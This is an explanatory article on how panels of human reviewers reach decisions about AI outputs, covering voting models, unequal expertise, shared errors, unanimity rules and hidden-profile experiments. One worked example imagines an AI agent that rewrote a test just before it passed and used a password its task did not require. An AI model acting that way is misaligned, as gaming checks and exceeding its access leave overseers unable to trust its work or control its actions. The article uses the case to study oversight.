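# How groups of human reviewers reach decisions about AI outputs

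## What a review panel does and what can go wrong

A review panel is two or more people who must reach one decision about an AI system's output or conduct. The output may be an answer to a medical question, computer code or a translation. Conduct is what an AI agent does when it works on a task by itself, such as which files it opens or deletes. Some panels decide whether an answer is true, others decide how harmful it is, and some can stop a system from running. Review panels have much in common with juries and committees, which psychologists have studied for decades, but research on panels that review AI has barely begun.

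### Why people review AI outputs

Developers want AI systems to behave in ways that people prefer, but for most tasks nobody can write those preferences down completely in advance, so developers ask people. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement enters at every stage: people curate the data from which a model learns, state preferences between its answers, audit the system and monitor it while it works.

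The most far-reaching use of reviewers' judgments is in training. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare candidate answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to those preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the reviewers on a great many answers that none of them will read. If the reviewers favored long answers, or answers that agreed with their own views, the language model can learn to produce them.

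People also label outputs as harmful or harmless, and developers use the labels to test models or to check an automated judge. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 AI outputs as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, so researchers could check how closely an AI judge's labels matched the human ones.

Reviewers may also be asked to approve what an AI system does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when a risk calls for it. They can intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or passing the decision upwards. In the paper's medical example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. European law already requires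 human oversight for high-risk AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, expects the same need to arise with AI agents that may pursue aims of their own. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, AISI predicts that automated filters will do the early screening and that any costly action they trigger will eventually go to a human for confirmation.

All of this depends on reviewers being able to recognise a good output, and increasingly they cannot. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, warn that as AI systems overtake people in many domains, those who give feedback can no longer evaluate whether an output is correct, helpful or safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not show that work is right on research tasks with no clear test of success.

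### Why the work goes to more than one person

A single reviewer is a shaky instrument even on ordinary material. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompt and response. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. They gave the same label to 92.57% of the pairs, which sounds high, but most of the pairs were harmless in both readers' eyes, and two people who wave nearly everything through will agree most of the time. The published figures imply that at least one of them saw harm in 171 pairs and that both saw it in only 93. On the cases that matter most to a safety team, then, the verdict depended a good deal on who happened to be reading. (Neither reader need have been careless. They may have drawn the line in different places.)

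In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which covers 225 prompts that two or more people had rated on a four-point harm scale, annotators agreed most about prompts that were completely harmful or completely safe, and less about those in between. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models acting as annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples from a public data set. The researchers expect human annotators to differ more, based on earlier work, but they did not measure this.

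Adding reviewers to a panel can help in two ways. The first is by cancelling out individual quirks. If one reviewer is too strict and another too lax, their combined verdict may be more accurate, even if they never speak. The second is by bringing in knowledge that a single reviewer would lack, which helps only if the person who has it shares it and the panel uses it. Institutions often prefer groups when the stakes are high. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child-protection teams that used an algorithm, lists juries, parole boards, health care boards and hiring committees as examples. This preference is weak evidence that groups decide better, and the researchers could not compare their teams, most of which had four to six workers, with individuals doing the same job.

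### Three reviewers and a drug dose

Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot, and three reviewers must decide whether to release or block one of its answers. A patient has asked how to take a new medicine. The answer is clear and polite and mentions side effects, but it tells the patient to take one tablet a day, when patients are supposed to take this medicine once a week. One reviewer, a pharmacist, sees the error at once. The other two, a software engineer and an administrator, see a sensible answer much like others they have approved.

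The pharmacist is an informed member, meaning a panel member who knows something relevant to the correct decision that most of the others don't. Blocking is the severe judgement, meaning a decision at the harsh end of the panel's options, such as a shutdown, a guilty verdict or a top harm rating. Here the severe judgement is also correct, but only because of the dose. If the medicine were a daily one, and the administrator had half-remembered a warning about some other drug, a panel that blocked the answer would have kept good advice from a patient. A harsher panel is not necessarily more accurate, but evidence of harshness and evidence of accuracy are easily mistaken for each other.

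### From private reading to recorded outcome

Each member of a panel usually starts by reading the output alone. AISI lists limited attention, prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human ratings, and notes that reviewers who see almost entirely acceptable material will struggle to stay alert for the rare failure. Liu and colleagues found that the way an argument is presented can change readers' verdicts even when the evidence stays the same. In the drug case, though, reading more carefully would not help. The engineer could read the answer five times and still find nothing wrong with it, and a fourth reviewer with no training in pharmacy would probably pass it too. The panel would need outside information, such as a reference book, and time to consult it.

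Each member then forms a first opinion, perhaps with a numerical confidence rating. Two members may read the same words in the same way and still disagree, because one blocks at a slight risk and the other only at a grave one. A written standard reduces this disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. The order of speaking can also influence opinions. If members announce their views in turn and the pharmacist speaks last, she has already heard two votes for release, so the opinion she gives is not quite independent. A panel can avoid this by having everyone write down an answer before anyone talks. Researchers also need these written answers to tell whether the discussion changed any minds, and in which direction.

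Deliberation is discussion among members before the final decision. It is the pharmacist's one chance to share what only she knows. She may say nothing because the others seem sure or the meeting is running late. The group may spend its time on what everyone can already see, such as the answer's tone. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that different members hold separately. The pharmacist may also speak but fail to convince her colleagues, who cannot check the dose from memory and so have to judge whether to trust her. AISI observes that non-experts can gauge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, so a pharmacist who sounds certain is more likely to persuade them than a hesitant one. An assured administrator may even talk her out of a correct view.

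The panel then needs a decision rule, a procedure for combining members' opinions into one decision. Data-labeling projects tend to use simple rules. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), on harmful social media posts about American elections, describes majority voting as common practice for subjective labels and uses three annotators per post. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten people judged each item. The item received the label that more than half of them chose, and a five–five split counted as a tie. For *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer decided the final labels.

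The same three opinions about the drug answer can yield opposite results under different rules:

- Under majority rule the panel releases the answer by two votes to one.
- Under averaging, with harm ratings of 9, 2 and 1 out of 10, the mean is 4, and a panel that blocks at 5 or above lets the answer through.
- In a confidence-weighted vote each member's choice counts in proportion to the confidence that member reports. If the pharmacist reports 95 and the others 40 and 45, the panel blocks by 95 to 85. If each of the others reports 60, it releases by 120 to 95.
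- Under unanimity the pharmacist can hold out, and what follows depends on the default. If a deadlocked panel's answer goes out anyway, her refusal achieves nothing. If it stays back until everyone agrees, she prevails without having persuaded anybody.

A senior reviewer with the last word would make the result hang on whether that one person knows the drug.

The recorded outcome often leaves out much of the decision behind it. A "safe" label looks the same whether the panel voted three to nil or two to one with a pharmacist against. If the label is wrong and goes into training, the training data includes the error but not the dissent. Some projects record a little more. *IndicSafe*, for example, let annotators add a written justification in ambiguous cases. A correct outcome can also have no effect. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need both to understand when action is necessary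 and to have the control to carry it out, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A panel may be in that position if its "block" is only advice to a product team.

### Voting, discussion and forced consensus

Talking and agreeing are separate acts, and confusing them causes a good deal of misunderstanding about groups. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three procedures. In independent voting, members never confer, and the decision rule alone turns their votes into a result. In deliberation without a consensus requirement, members talk and then each gives a final answer, which may still differ from the others'. In forced consensus, members must settle on a single shared answer.

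The pharmacist's position is different in each of these three situations. Independent voting protects her from pressure, but her opinion is only one vote among three, and the other reviewers don't hear her reasons. In free discussion she can explain her reasons, and nobody has to give way. A consensus requirement adds the wish to finish, which puts pressure on whoever is in the minority, right or wrong. A unanimous verdict then no longer shows what each member believes. So if groups got worse "after discussion", either the discussion or the requirement to agree could have misled them, and the remedies differ. This distinction matters for Carro and colleagues' own results because their human groups talked without having to agree, and only AI models served as judges under forced consensus.

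### What kinds of evidence exist

Few experiments have directly studied human panels that review AI outputs. Carro and colleagues report that earlier experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge, used one judge at a time, and they call multi-judge arrangements "underexplored". AISI still lists as open questions whether it helps to pool several raters, weight them by confidence or let them discuss before they rate. Annotation projects employ many people, but the annotators mostly work separately, and the projects mainly measure whether labels match rather than whether they are correct.

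The rest of the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields, and some studies apply to review panels better than others. How well a study applies depends mostly on whether a correct answer existed, whether a member who knew it could prove it to the others, and whether the group had to agree.

Formal models give exact results about voting and shared error, but real panels may not meet their assumptions. In laboratory groups, experimenters can control who knows what and can score the answer, although the members are often strangers with little at stake. Mock juries offer the closest look at severe judgements and at the effects of panel size and time limits, but many of their cases have no verifiably correct verdict. Working panels in research funding, medicine and the courts have real expertise and their decisions have real consequences, but researchers can seldom assign people to them at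 random. A smaller body of experiments involves AI, either as an adviser whose recommendation the group can see or as the author of arguments the group must judge. Laws, company procedures and the records of existing oversight bodies show who sits on a panel and what it has the authority to stop, but they show much less about how well it decides.

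## Formal models of voting, expertise and shared error

A formal model reduces a panel to a few numbers, such as how often each member is right, how often their mistakes coincide, and how many votes a decision requires.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is likely to be right. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the assumptions behind Condorcet's jury theorem. Every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Voters judge independently of each other and of any outside influence. Each picks one of two options, and the majority wins. If these assumptions hold, the chance that a panel with an odd number of members decides correctly rises with its size and approaches certainty.

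If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in another 44.1%, because there are three ways to choose the one who errs and each has a probability of 14.7%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Five such reviewers reach 83.7% and seven reach 87.4%, so each extra pair adds less than the one before. When reviewers do worse than chance, larger panels are less accurate. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right in 35.2% of cases and a majority of five in 31.7%.

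Even a good panel will often disagree, so a safety team should not take a split vote as proof that its panel has failed. The three reviewers at 70% split two to one in 63% of cases. A split verdict is right only 70% of the time, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave the evidence of one reviewer, while a unanimous verdict is right 92.7% of the time. Larger panels also divide often. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that with twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers stand on each side in about 61% of consultations. The paper is about people who consult several AI models, but the mathematics is the same for human reviewers.

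### How much the expert's vote should count

Now suppose that on questions about medicines the pharmacist from the drug-dose panel is right 90% of the time, and the engineer and the administrator are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right in three situations:

- All three are right (32.4%).
- The pharmacist and one colleague are right (43.2%).
- Both colleagues are right and the pharmacist is wrong (3.6%).

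The total is 79.2%, well below the 90% that the pharmacist would achieve alone, so adding the two colleagues has made the decision less accurate even though both are better than chance. Condorcet's result that accuracy rises steadily as the group grows depends on everyone being equally accurate.

When panel members differ in accuracy, the panel should weight their votes. Suppose that the answer is as likely to be dangerous as safe before anyone votes. A member with accuracy p votes "block" with probability p if the answer is dangerous and 1 − p if it is safe, so her vote to block multiplies the odds of danger by p/(1 − p). A vote to release divides them by the same amount. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each vote should therefore count for log(p/(1 − p)), and the panel should choose the side with the larger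 total. Nitzan and Paroush, and separately Shapley and Grofman, proved in the early 1980s that no other rule does better when voters are independent.

With natural logarithms, the pharmacist's weight is 2.20 and each colleague's is 0.41. The two colleagues have a combined weight of 0.81, so the best weighted vote always matches her opinion. If she wants to block and they both want to release, the odds of danger are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1. It would take six colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, all disagreeing with her, to outvote her.

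This result depends heavily on the even starting odds. If only one answer in twenty is dangerous, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same three votes bring them to 4 to 19, a 17% chance of danger. Blocking is still the better choice if releasing a dangerous answer would do more than about five times as much harm as withholding a good one. So besides weighting the votes as evidence, the panel has to decide how much evidence it needs before it blocks an answer.

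In practice nobody knows the members' exact accuracies. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) models a conference chair who has to guess them. In one example, five reviewers have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. Under the optimal weights, the best reviewer alone decides the outcome and is right 90% of the time. A chair who is right only 60% of the time, and who rates reviewers by how likely they are to agree with the chair, gives the best reviewer too little weight, but the panel is still right 89.8% of the time. A rough estimate of who is more accurate can thus recover almost all of the benefit of optimal weighting, provided the chair is better than chance. In the paper's simulations, adding more chairs rarely helped. A panel could also weight votes by confidence, a method researchers have tested on people.

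### Social decision schemes

The models so far assume that members vote without talking. In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed social decision schemes to model the effect of discussion. The modeller lists every way a group's opinions might initially be split and works out how likely each split is. For each one, a scheme gives the probability that the group ends up with the correct answer. Multiplying the two probabilities for each split and adding the results gives the group's predicted success rate.

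Suppose that 30% of people know the answer to a question and everyone else starts with a wrong one. Among panels of three, all three members know the answer in 2.7% of cases, two in 18.9%, one in 44.1% and none in 34.3%. Under the "truth wins" scheme, one member who knows the answer is enough, so 65.7% of panels succeed. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members must know it, so 21.6% succeed. The two schemes differ only for panels with a single informed member, which is the pharmacist's situation. If such members persuaded their colleagues half the time, about 44% of panels would succeed.

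Panel size affects the three schemes very differently, as the same calculation for larger panels makes clear:

| Panel size | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.7% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 67.1% | 12.6% |

A larger panel is more likely to include someone who knows the answer, but it benefits only if that person can persuade the others, and under majority rule it does worse. Advice to add more reviewers is therefore incomplete without some idea of how persuasive a correct minority will be. Experimenters can estimate this by measuring how many people solve a problem alone, then comparing the success rate of real groups with the rate each decision scheme predicts. However, they can't tell from a match what happened in the discussion. A success rate of 44% could mean that every lone expert had an even chance of persuading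 their group, or that half were certain to succeed and the other half had no chance.

Agent-based models also simulate the discussion itself. Simulated members follow programmed rules and influence one another over many rounds before the group's decision is recorded. In *Talk isn't always cheap* (2026), members revise their beliefs toward those of people who seem expert, but they also conform to win approval. Discussion helps when the group recognises expertise without isolating anyone, which the paper calls "certification". It does harm when members conform one after another and useful dissent disappears, which the paper calls "censoring". In the working-paper version, groups could outperform their best member if members typically recognised each other's relative expertise at better than chance and nobody was isolated or part of a clique. Adding a few members who were immune to conformity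 could improve decisions, even if those members were no better than chance at recognising expertise.

In simulations by Stein, a sociologist at the University of Groningen, where members had conflicting interests, a polite style of argument could produce either more agreement or more accurate beliefs, depending on what members knew at the start. *Social Influence in Legal Deliberations* (Fershtman and Segal, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that whoever designs the procedure can make a favored outcome more likely even when all members have the same information. These models identify ways a discussion could go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often real discussions do, because the results follow from rules of influence that the modellers chose.

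### Shared errors and a shared AI adviser

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers, each right 70% of the time on their own, share an AI tool that is right 60% of the time. In half of the cases they all copy its recommendation. In the other half they ignore it and vote independently, and their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Overall, their majority is right in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 69.2% of cases, slightly less often than one reviewer working alone.

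Even if the AI were right 70% of the time, as often as each reviewer, the panel's accuracy would still fall from 78.4% to 74.2%, because in half of the cases all three reviewers copy the AI's answer instead of judging independently. Copying the AI helps this panel only if the AI is right more than 78.4% of the time. The AI should therefore be compared with the whole panel, since an AI that is more accurate than each individual reviewer can still make the panel less accurate.

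Theorists usually represent shared influence with an "opinion leader", a non-voter whose choice each voter copies with some probability. Karge shows that when the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of that probability. So if each reviewer copies such a leader half the time, any two reviewers' votes have a correlation of 0.25.

Karge, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) replace the leader with an AI in *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*. Each panel member forms an opinion, sees the AI's recommendation and then either copies it or keeps the original opinion. The model's guarantee for large panels no longer holds beyond a certain threshold, as the example of reviewers who are right 70% of the time illustrates. When the AI is wrong, a reviewer can be right only by not copying it, so the probability of being right is 0.7 × (1 − c),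 where c is the chance of copying. Once c exceeds about 29%, this probability drops below one half. The majority is then more likely to be wrong than right whenever the AI is wrong, and adding reviewers makes a wrong majority even more likely.

Karge and colleagues also give an example with fifty people and three possible diagnoses. Before seeing any advice, people are on average 30 percentage points more likely to choose the correct diagnosis than either of the others. The formula guarantees a success rate of at least 79%. If an AI that is right 20% of the time joins the group and each person has a 10% chance of copying it, the guarantee falls to 16%. This is the worst case, and the true success rate could be much higher. The guarantee falls even when the AI is always right, which Karge and colleagues attribute to the way the formula was derived. The example suggests that a small amount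 of copying can undermine a mathematical guarantee, but it is weaker evidence that copying would ruin a real panel's decisions. Experiments are needed to establish how often groups copy an AI.

Correlated errors also limit how accurate a very large panel can be. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. Among open-weight models from different families, the underlying error correlation averaged about 0.6. In their model, if each member is right 80% of the time and errors have that correlation, a majority vote would still be wrong in about 14% of cases even with a very large panel, compared with 20% for a single member. The voters were all AI models, so the 0.6 figure does not carry over to people. But the limit applies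 to any group with shared errors, and human reviewers can acquire such errors from having the same training, guidelines and software.

Li and Hai also found that choosing how many votes to require mattered more than modelling the correlations between votes. They scored committees by the average loss from their errors, which was 60.25 under majority rule. Choosing the threshold to suit the losses from the two kinds of error, while treating votes as independent, cut the average to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations cut it to 50.77. When wrongly accepting something carried the greater loss, the best rule required more approvals.

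A panel's voting record may help show whether its members judge independently. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often advisers split with how often independent advisers would. The three reviewers should split in 63% of cases if they are independent, but in only 31.5% if they all copy the AI half the time. Easy questions and differences in ability can also reduce splits, so a safety team would have to rule those out first.

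### Requiring unanimity

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, even though the rule seems to protect the innocent. By the same reasoning, requiring a review panel to agree unanimously before blocking an AI output may make it more likely to block harmless ones.

In their model, each juror has private evidence, wants the correct verdict and thinks strategically about the other votes. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. As Feddersen explained in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), a juror who believes the defendant is innocent may therefore reason that, if their vote matters, the others must all have seen signs of guilt, and so vote to convict.

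Suppose the three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, half of all outputs are harmful, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If one reviewer sees nothing wrong with an output, her vote matters only if both colleagues vote to block. If they are voting honestly, the two signs of harm and her one sign of safety together imply a 70% chance that the output is harmful, so she should vote to block despite her own reading. But if everyone always did this, votes to block would carry no information. In the model's equilibrium, a pattern of voting that no member can improve on by changing strategy alone, a reviewer who sees nothing wrong votes to block 31% of the time. The panel then blocks 14.1% of harmless outputs, compared with 2.7% if everyone voted honestly.

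A unanimity rule would block 20.5% of harmless outputs with eleven reviewers, a larger share than with three. Majority rule would block 21.6% with three reviewers and only 7.8% with eleven, so unanimity protects harmless outputs better in the small panel and much worse in the large one. Under unanimity, the error rate never falls to zero, however large the panel. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this the "Jury Paradox".

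Critics point out that in real juries, a lone vote to acquit usually produces a hung jury and perhaps a retrial, not an acquittal, and that jurors talk before they vote. Coughlan (2000) added mistrials and communication to the model in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. In his 1997 working paper, he identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium in each case, and finds that unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other voting rule. Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that the model was "not a claim about how people actually reason", and that the voting rule would not matter if jurors shared all their information first.

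Laboratory evidence partly supports each side. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six under majority or unanimity rules, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict, but the groups' decisions departed from the theory. The argument is therefore a weak reason to avoid unanimity in a three-person panel that discusses its decisions. It is stronger when several people must approve a decision separately, because each can assume that the others know something but cannot ask them.

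### When agreement is a warning

A unanimous vote can also be less reliable than a split one. In the panel with the shared AI, the three reviewers are right 68.8% of the time when they all agree, compared with 70% for the majority when they split two to one, because they can split only in cases where they voted independently.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* develops this idea for courts under political pressure. Its central example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which according to the Talmud acquitted a defendant whom all the judges voted to convict. Dewan explains the rule as a defence against capture. In the model, a court is captured with probability λ, in which case it convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. Otherwise it is free, and its judges vote independently on their own evidence. An outsider sees only the votes. A single vote to acquit proves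 that the court was free, so the remaining votes count as real evidence, whereas a unanimous conviction may come from either kind of court.

How likely must capture be before unanimity becomes the weaker evidence? If a free judge is right with probability p, a unanimous conviction by n judges is more likely for a guilty defendant than an innocent one by the ratio

[(1 − λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ].

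For a conviction with one dissent, the ratio is (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power n − 2. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous conviction is weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction with one dissent once the chance of capture exceeds about 17%. With five judges, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. Five independent judges at 70% will seldom all agree, so when five judges do agree, pressure is a plausible explanation even if it seemed unlikely beforehand.

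Feddersen and Pesendorfer criticise requiring unanimity because it encourages honest jurors to vote against their evidence. Dewan considers a court that can convict by majority, where the danger is trusting a unanimous result that someone has arranged. Dewan's argument is weaker if guilty defendants are much more likely than innocent ones to face a captured court, because a unanimous conviction can then remain strong evidence of guilt. The rule Dewan discusses also cannot stop someone who packs a court with a reliable majority and tolerates a few dissenters, and it works poorly if a fake dissent is easy to arrange. Dewan thinks written reasons and a permanent record make faking harder.

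Dewan writes about pressure to convict. At a company that wants to launch a product, reviewers would more plausibly be under pressure to approve its release, so a unanimous "safe" would be the verdict to distrust. The company could ask whether the reviewers reached their opinions separately and whether anyone had told them which answer was wanted. Blocking everything they unanimously approve would not be sensible, since most of the company's outputs may be harmless.

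### Assumptions that fail in real panels

The most misleading assumption may be that each person has a single accuracy. The engineer and the administrator may be right 60% of the time across all questions about medicines but only 10% of the time when the error is a plausible-looking dose. On those cases, which are the ones the panel exists for, a majority vote with the pharmacist would be right 17.2% of the time, not 79.2%.

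Reviewers also make two kinds of error, approving bad answers and rejecting good ones, and a single accuracy figure combines them. Suppose the engineer approves 95% of good answers and 90% of dangerous ones. If most answers are good, he will usually be right, but his approval is very weak evidence that an answer is good. Li and Hai avoid this problem by estimating separate approval rates for good and bad cases. A safety team could do the same by mixing outputs with known faults into its reviewers' ordinary work.

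Most of these models also assume that there is a correct answer and that members want to find it. Reviewers can check a dose, but whether they judge a joke harmful may depend on each reviewer's threshold for harm, and a difference in values is not an error, however the votes are weighted. Members may also have other aims, such as meeting a deadline or pleasing a manager. Harm ratings often have more than two levels, and a panel may be able to escalate a case instead of deciding it. Karge describes extensions of Condorcet's theorem to several options and unequal voters, but their strongest results are for very large groups and offer little assurance about a panel of three.

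## Laboratory groups in which one or two members know more

Psychologists run experiments to measure how easily an informed member wins over the rest of a group, which modellers can choose by assumption. The experimenters give members different facts, let them talk, and record which facts come up and what the group decides. Much of this work uses hidden profiles, which are problems that a group can solve only by pooling its members' facts.

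### The student election experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate, such as grades, hobbies and views on dormitory rules, and used other students' ratings to sort the facts into good, neutral and bad. Candidate A had eight good facts, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. A was the best candidate only in the sense that he had more of the qualities students valued.

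The groups differed in who read what:

- In 18 groups, every member read all 16 facts about each candidate.
- In 21 groups, each member read ten facts about each candidate, a selection that made A look poor and B look good. For A, it contained two good points, four neutral and four bad. For B, it contained four good, five neutral and one bad.
- In another 18 groups, members again read only two of A's good points each, but two members' material favoured B and the other two members' material favoured C.

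When the facts were divided, no two of the four group members read the same good points about A, so together they knew all eight. The students wrote down a private preference, handed back their reading and listed what they remembered. Then they met, talked and made a choice. Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that other members might know things they did not.

| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
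|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided facts, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided facts, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

In the groups with divided facts, support for A fell slightly after discussion, though it would have risen if members had pooled what they knew. After discussion, members of those groups remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had read beforehand. Groups split between B and C did no better than those that leaned towards B, although Stasser and Titus had expected the split to make groups search more thoroughly.

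### A hidden profile for a review panel

Suppose an AI agent has updated a hospital's appointment system, and three reviewers must approve or block the update. All three know that the agent finished on time and that the automated tests passed. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. For simplicity, every fact counts equally.

| Reviewer | Facts for approving | Facts for blocking | First opinion |
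|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | On time; tests passed | The agent rewrote a test just before it passed | Approve |
| Security officer | On time; tests passed | The agent used a password its task did not require | Approve |
| Administrator | On time; tests passed | Two clinics report missing appointments | Approve |
| All three together | Two facts | Three facts | Block |

If the members of this panel vote without talking, all three vote for approval, so no decision rule can produce the right answer, even one that weights votes by expertise or confidence. Nobody on this panel knows the right answer until all three have spoken, whereas the pharmacist on the drug-dose panel knew it from the start and had to persuade two colleagues.

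Pooling facts can also make a panel more lenient. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people all know the same two facts that incriminate a suspect, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. If they decide by confidence-weighted vote, they convict, although the evidence as a whole favours acquittal.

### Why the facts fail to change the decision

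One explanation is that a fact has more chances to come up when more people know it. If each of the three reviewers has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know comes up 87.5% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 50% of the time. The three reasons for blocking, each known to only one reviewer, all come up in only one discussion in eight. With six reviewers, a fact that everyone knows comes up 98% of the time, but a fact that only one of them knows still comes up 50% of the time.

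Experiments support this account, though it does not explain everything. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, found a similar bias among senior business executives who gathered their own information about job candidates. The executives most often mentioned facts that all of them had found, and least often those that only one had found. The processes behind this seemed to differ from those in the laboratory, but the result makes it harder to blame the bias on inexperienced students or on the way experimenters hand out facts.

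Groups may also treat a meeting as a negotiation, in which members announce their preferences, see which has the most support and settle on it. Gigone and Hastie tested this in 1993 by asking three-person groups to estimate students' grades. A fact influenced a group's estimate mainly through the estimates that members had made before they met. If the reviewers of the appointment system all begin by saying "I'd approve it", they may see no reason to discuss it further.

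People may also judge new facts by their first opinion, even when nobody is pressuring them. To test this, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) had each participant form a preference from partial information and then read an invented discussion that contained every fact but reached no decision. Few participants found the best answer when the partial information had pointed to a different one. They rated facts more highly when those facts fitted their preference, and this bias helped explain why they kept their first choice.

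In the invented discussion, however, other members confirmed the facts they shared with the participant. Psychologists call this social validation, and earlier experiments had found that it makes a fact seem more accurate and relevant. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, separated its effect from that of first preferences. They gave some participants information that favoured candidate C. The facts that the imaginary colleagues confirmed favoured B, and the full set of facts favoured A. After reading everything, 58% stayed with C, 19% chose B and 23% chose A. When participants' own information and the confirmed facts both favoured B, 58% also stayed with B. People therefore don't need confirmation to hold on to a mistaken preference, though it may influence them in other settings.

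In a second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues replaced the discussion with three lists of facts. Of 16 people who read one list and stated a preference before seeing the others, 25% chose the best candidate. Of 18 who received all three lists together, 78% did. Because both sets of people read the same facts with the same repetitions, the difference counts against repetition as the main cause of failure, at least when people can read the facts in lists. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that people give repeated facts too much weight because they fail to allow for the repetition.

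Only one of 15 real three-person groups (7%) solved the same problem. Suppose a group needed just one member who could find the answer after seeing all the facts. With a 25% success rate per person, 58% of groups would succeed, and 42% would fail even after sharing every fact. Early preferences could therefore cause a large share of failures, but the drop from 58% to 7% suggests that discussion itself causes more. These percentages are rough because there were so few groups and individuals.

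### Results across many experiments

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes their finding: groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. If "eight times" refers to odds, as is common in such analyses, a problem that 80% of fully informed groups solve would be solved by about 33% of groups with divided facts. If it refers to probability, the figure would be 10%. The loss is large either way, but the experimenters deliberately arranged the facts so that first impressions were wrong. A safety team therefore can't use the result to estimate how often its own reviewers' first impressions will mislead them.

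Lu and colleagues also found that the share of unshared facts a group mentioned predicted the quality of its decision better than the share of its discussion spent on them. A panel may therefore gain more from ensuring that each reviewer's facts are mentioned once than from discussing any one of them at length.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. Its correlations are corrected for measurement error, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member knew and 0.32 for talking openly in general. A friendly, talkative panel may therefore still fail to bring out what the pharmacist knows.

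The relationship was stronger when researchers measured performance by people's ratings of a team (0.51) than when they used objective measures such as profit or a simulation score (0.21), though each figure rests on eight studies or fewer. Raters may think well of a team because it communicates well, and profits also depend on much that a team can't control. The benefit of sharing information is well supported, but 0.42 probably overstates how much sharing would improve an outcome such as the number of dangerous outputs a panel catches.

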